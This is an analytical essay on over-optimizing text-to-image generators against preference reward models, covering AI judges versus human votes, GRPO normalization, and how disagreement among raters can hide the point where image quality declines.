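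However, the researchers optimized only the prompts, not the generator, and each search scored at most 100 rewritten versions. Tuning a generator's weights can teach it to make pictures that the original would almost never produce, so the damage may be worse and of a different kind. Still, even this short search made the images less popular when it used HPSv3.

We can also infer very little about agreement from the 58%, since by the formula above two raters may have agreed as little as 51% of the time. All the viewers may have slightly preferred the original on every prompt. HPSv3 may instead have made the pictures worse for some prompts and better for others, with everyone agreeing about which. Or most viewers may have disliked the saturated look while a few enjoyed it.

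The researchers' data may be enough to distinguish between these explanations. Nine images per prompt make 36 pairs, or 648 across the 18 prompts, so each pair received about twelve judgments. The published ranking combines everyone's votes, but individual win rates would show whether a few viewers consistently chose HPSv3's images.

### Falling quality according to AI judges

The Arena training study, *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, tuned the weights of a strong generator, FLUX.2 [dev], on preference alone, using either PickScore or the study's own Arena reward model. Each run lasted 150 rounds and produced 172,800 images. The reward kept rising, but the study's measure of quality soon leveled off and then fell.

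For that measure, an AI model, Google's Gemini-3.5-flash, took the place of human raters. It compared images from five stages of each run with the original generator's images on 1,000 prompts, judging each pair twice, once in each order. The generator tuned on the Arena reward model won 50.7% of these comparisons at its best stage, while the one tuned on PickScore won less than 50% at every stage.

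Gemini also judged prompt fidelity and general visual quality separately. On fidelity, both tuned generators lost to the original and kept getting worse. On visual quality, the generator tuned on the Arena reward model stayed level with or ahead of the original. The researchers' explanation is that a single preference score lets gains in beauty make up for losses in fidelity, so the generator can raise its score while leaving out more and more of the prompt.

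Whether a person would see a decline in these images therefore depends on how they weigh faithfulness to the prompt against attractiveness. Someone who needs every item in the prompt should object early, while someone who wants an attractive picture might never object. Gemini's overall verdict also reflects a particular weighting, because only one of the seven criteria in its rubric covers beauty, realism and visual errors. With a rubric that gave more weight to beauty, Gemini might have placed the decline later.

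The researchers also had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 judge the images, and repeated the experiment on Ideogram 4, another open generator. The table gives win rates against the original generator at the best stage of each run.

| Generator | Reward | Gemini-3.5-flash | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2 [dev] | Arena reward model | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| FLUX.2 [dev] | PickScore | 46.1% | 51.7% |
| Ideogram 4 | Arena reward model | 26.6% | 28.5% |
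| Ideogram 4 | PickScore | 33.4% | 40.3% |

For FLUX.2, the two judges disagreed about which reward had done more harm. Gemini preferred the generator tuned on the Arena reward model, and GPT-5.4 preferred the one tuned on PickScore. For Ideogram 4, both judges found that each reward had made the generator clearly worse, even though the researchers had added a separate reward for rendering text correctly. Two AI models can't represent the range of human taste, but like the human voters, they agreed more when the damage was greater.

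Rewarding FLUX.2 only for passing a checklist of requested content also made its images worse. The tuned model won 36.6% of comparisons judged by Gemini and 36.7% of those judged by GPT-5.4. Its images lost detail and left out some of the requested style and scenery, so even a rater who cares mostly about prompt fidelity may reject them.

### How well the AI judges predicted human votes

Arena's users voted on both the original versions of three generators and the versions that the researchers had tuned with a combination of rewards. Their votes allow a rough check on the two AI judges. The human figures below are the win rates implied by the Arena scores.

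| Tuned generator, against its original | Arena users | Gemini-3.5-flash | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2 [dev], first version | 58% | 64% | 56% |
| FLUX.2 [dev], final version | 60% | 66% | 57% |
| Ideogram 4 | 53% | 55% | 62% |

Both AI judges always got the direction of the change right, but they were off on its size by up to nine points. Given errors of that size, a win rate of 27% probably reflects a decline that most people would see, while at 42% or 51% human raters could have judged either way. But all three generators in the comparison had improved, so it doesn't test how well the judges recognize a decline.

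The researchers could have settled the question by submitting one of the generators tuned on preference alone to Arena's leaderboard. If Arena's voters, most of whom wrote the prompts themselves, had preferred the tuned images despite the missing content, the generator would not have been over-optimized by their standard.

### Damage that people can point to

People are more likely to agree about damage they can identify in the image. The Arena researchers examined 205 failures of their first tuned version of FLUX.2 and found two recurring problems, unrequested garbled lettering, such as meaningless strings on a napkin, and a drift towards photorealism. Given a prompt for the storybook style of the illustrator Elsa Beskow, for instance, the tuned generator made something closer to a photograph.

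Anyone who notices the garbled napkin can see that it's an error. People are more likely to disagree about the photographic picture. Someone who knows Beskow's work will see that the style is wrong, but another viewer may prefer it to a faithful one.

Drift is also hard to recognize in a single image. The researchers' automatic check for photorealism compares each new image with one the original generator made from the same prompt, because the new image alone may not show whether the generator has changed. Raters face a similar problem with saturated color, since a person may enjoy one vivid poster but tire of the look after seeing it in fifty others. Showing raters whole sets of images, as Arabzadeh and colleagues did for ordinary generators, would make this drift easier to notice.

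When Hong and colleagues tuned Janus-Pro, HPS led to oversaturated color, and every reward led to duplicated limbs. Some people might like the color, but few would defend the limbs. The reward models did little to prevent the duplicated limbs. HPS scored the clean image higher in only 53% of the pairs that people had labeled for artifacts, and a separate aesthetic scorer did so in only 42%. The labels don't show how many viewers would notice the artifacts or mind them.

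GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, used three qualities to score the results of the HPS tuning for two versions of Janus-Pro, one with one billion parameters and one with seven billion.

| Quality | Small, before | Small, after | Large, before | Large, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency with the prompt | 0.242 | 0.296 | 0.434 | 0.416 |
| Realism | 0.355 | 0.452 | 0.547 | 0.475 |
| Beauty | 0.379 | 0.612 | 0.553 | 0.653 |

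After tuning, the small version improved on all three scores, while the large version scored higher on beauty but lower on consistency and realism. Under the benchmark's weights of 70%, 20% and 10%, the large version's combined score fell from 0.469 to 0.451. With equal weights, it would have risen from 0.511 to 0.515. Two people could therefore accept every number in the table and still disagree about whether the tuning had harmed the large version.

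### How tuning exaggerates a slight preference

Different reward models also push images towards different looks. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Pref-GRPO* that tuning on HPS v2 made images oversaturated, while tuning on UnifiedReward, another general scorer, made them unnaturally dark. A viewer who likes moody pictures might tolerate the darkness for longer than the oversaturation, while one who likes bright color might do the opposite. So the first people to object to one over-tuned generator may not be the first to object to another.

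Wang and colleagues trace the problem to a step in a common tuning method called GRPO. The generator makes a group of images from one prompt, and GRPO rescales each image's reward by subtracting the group average and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If the images are almost equally good, the standard deviation is tiny, and dividing by it turns a trivial difference into a large one.

For example, if a group contains two images that score 3.00 and 3.02, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that only 50.5% of raters would prefer the second. Rescaling turns these scores into −1 and +1. It does the same to scores of 3 and 6, although 95% of raters would prefer the second of those images. The method therefore pushes the generator just as hard towards an image that divides raters almost evenly as towards one that nearly everybody likes better. If the reward model consistently scores bright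 color slightly higher, thousands of such steps can turn that small bias into a strong and obvious style.

To fix this, they compare every pair of images in the group with a model that picks a winner, and use each image's share of wins as its reward. They report more stable training, fewer images that exploit the reward, and better prompt fidelity. But the winner of a close comparison still gets the same credit as the winner of a clear one, and with only two images in the group, the rescaled scores are again −1 and +1. The method may reduce the effect of small errors in the scores, but it gives the generator no signal when people disagree.

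### Two groups with different peaks

An invented example shows how raters can go from agreement to disagreement and back as tuning continues. Write $d$ for the distance from the original generator. Each group of viewers has the gold score

$$g(d)=d\,(1-\beta d)$$

which is Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curve with $\alpha$ set to 1, so the original generator scores 0.

Suppose half the viewers like strong color and have a $\beta$ of 0.1, while the other half dislike it and have a $\beta$ of 0.25. For the color lovers, the images are best at a distance of 5 and become worse than the original's beyond 10. For the others, they are best at 2 and become worse than the original's beyond 4.

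If everyone always votes for the image they score higher, the tuned generator wins every vote up to a distance of 4 and loses every vote beyond 10. Between 4 and 10 the vote is exactly even, because half of the viewers like the new images better and half like them less. A developer who saw only the even vote could wrongly conclude that the tuning had changed nothing.

Real votes also vary by chance. The table uses the Bradley–Terry formula to turn each group's gold score into the share of its votes that go to the tuned image over the original.

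| Distance | Color lovers' score | Others' score | Color lovers' votes for the tuned image | Others' votes for the tuned image | All votes for the tuned image | Agreement of two random viewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 1 | 83% | 73% | 78% | 66% |
| 4 | 2.4 | 0 | 92% | 50% | 71% | 59% |
| 6 | 2.4 | −3 | 92% | 5% | 48% | 50% |
| 8 | 1.6 | −8 | 83% | 0% | 42% | 51% |
| 10 | 0 | −15 | 50% | 0% | 25% | 63% |
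| 12 | −2.4 | −24 | 8% | 0% | 4% | 92% |

At a distance of 6, the overall vote is 48%, close to the 50.7% and 46.1% that Gemini gave FLUX.2. This 48% combines the votes of one group that nearly always prefers the tuned image and another that nearly always rejects it. The Arena study's results don't show that people are divided this way, but an overall figure near 50% can't rule it out.

Raters agree least at distances of 6 and 8. By the time agreement reaches 92%, both groups have lost more than they ever gained from the tuning. Raters can then confirm that the generator has been ruined, but the developer needed their advice much earlier, when they would have disagreed.

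The total can mislead even when the groups differ in size. If three quarters of the viewers love color, the tuned image gets 70% of the votes at a distance of 6. The developer would probably call that a success, although a quarter of the viewers are much worse off.

A decline also shows up late when raters compare tuned images only with the original. The color lovers' score starts to fall after a distance of 5, but at 8 they still prefer the tuned image to the original 83% of the time. If they could compare it with an image from distance 5, they would choose the earlier image 71% of the time. The PAMELA and Arena comparisons, which use an unoptimized image or generator as the baseline, could therefore miss the start of a decline. Xu and colleagues' comparisons between rounds of RAFT are better suited to finding it.

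### Measuring whether raters agree about a decline

A developer can check whether an even vote comes from raters with opposing preferences by calculating how often each rater chooses the tuned image. If every rater compares 100 pairs and has a 50% chance of choosing the tuned image each time, these rates should differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of about 5 points. At a distance of 6 in the example, the rates would cluster around 92% and 5%, with a standard deviation of more than 40 points, which even a small study would detect.

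The developer can run this check without guessing in advance which groups will disagree, which is useful because people with unusual taste seem to be scattered through the population. If raters' win rates vary more than chance would explain, the developer can look for what the dissenters have in common, such as their age, their experience with generated images or whether they wrote the prompts. The developer should then report the win rate for each group. Each group needs about 400 independent votes to give 80% power to distinguish a true win rate of 43% from an even split.

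Asking raters about prompt fidelity, beauty and errors separately can show why they disagree. If they agree that fidelity has fallen and beauty has risen, their overall votes may differ because they weigh the two differently, and collecting more votes won't remove that disagreement. If they disagree about beauty itself, the cause is taste or carelessness, and showing them the same pairs again would help to tell which. If the images have become worse on all three, the weights don't matter, because every reasonable way of combining the scores gives a lower total.

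The developer should also report a range of stopping points where groups differ. In the example, more tuning helps both groups up to a distance of 2 and harms both after 5. Between those distances, it helps the color lovers and harms the others. Averaging the two gold scores gives a single peak at about 2.9, but this assumes that one point of score means the same to both groups, which votes alone can't establish. Fitting one Bradley–Terry score to all the votes avoids that assumption but ranks each version by its average win rate, so the top-ranked version can depend on which other versions the developer included.

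Nobody seems to have published a study of this kind on an over-optimized image generator, though it would not be especially large. Developers usually save several versions of a generator during tuning, as the Arena researchers did. If 30 people compared each of five versions with the one saved just before it, on 100 prompts, they would make 15,000 comparisons, about twice as many as in PAMELA's user study. The results would show where each person thinks the images start to get worse. If most people choose the same version or the next one, any careful group of raters can tell the developer when to stop, but if their answers are spread over the whole run, the developer has to decide whose to follow.
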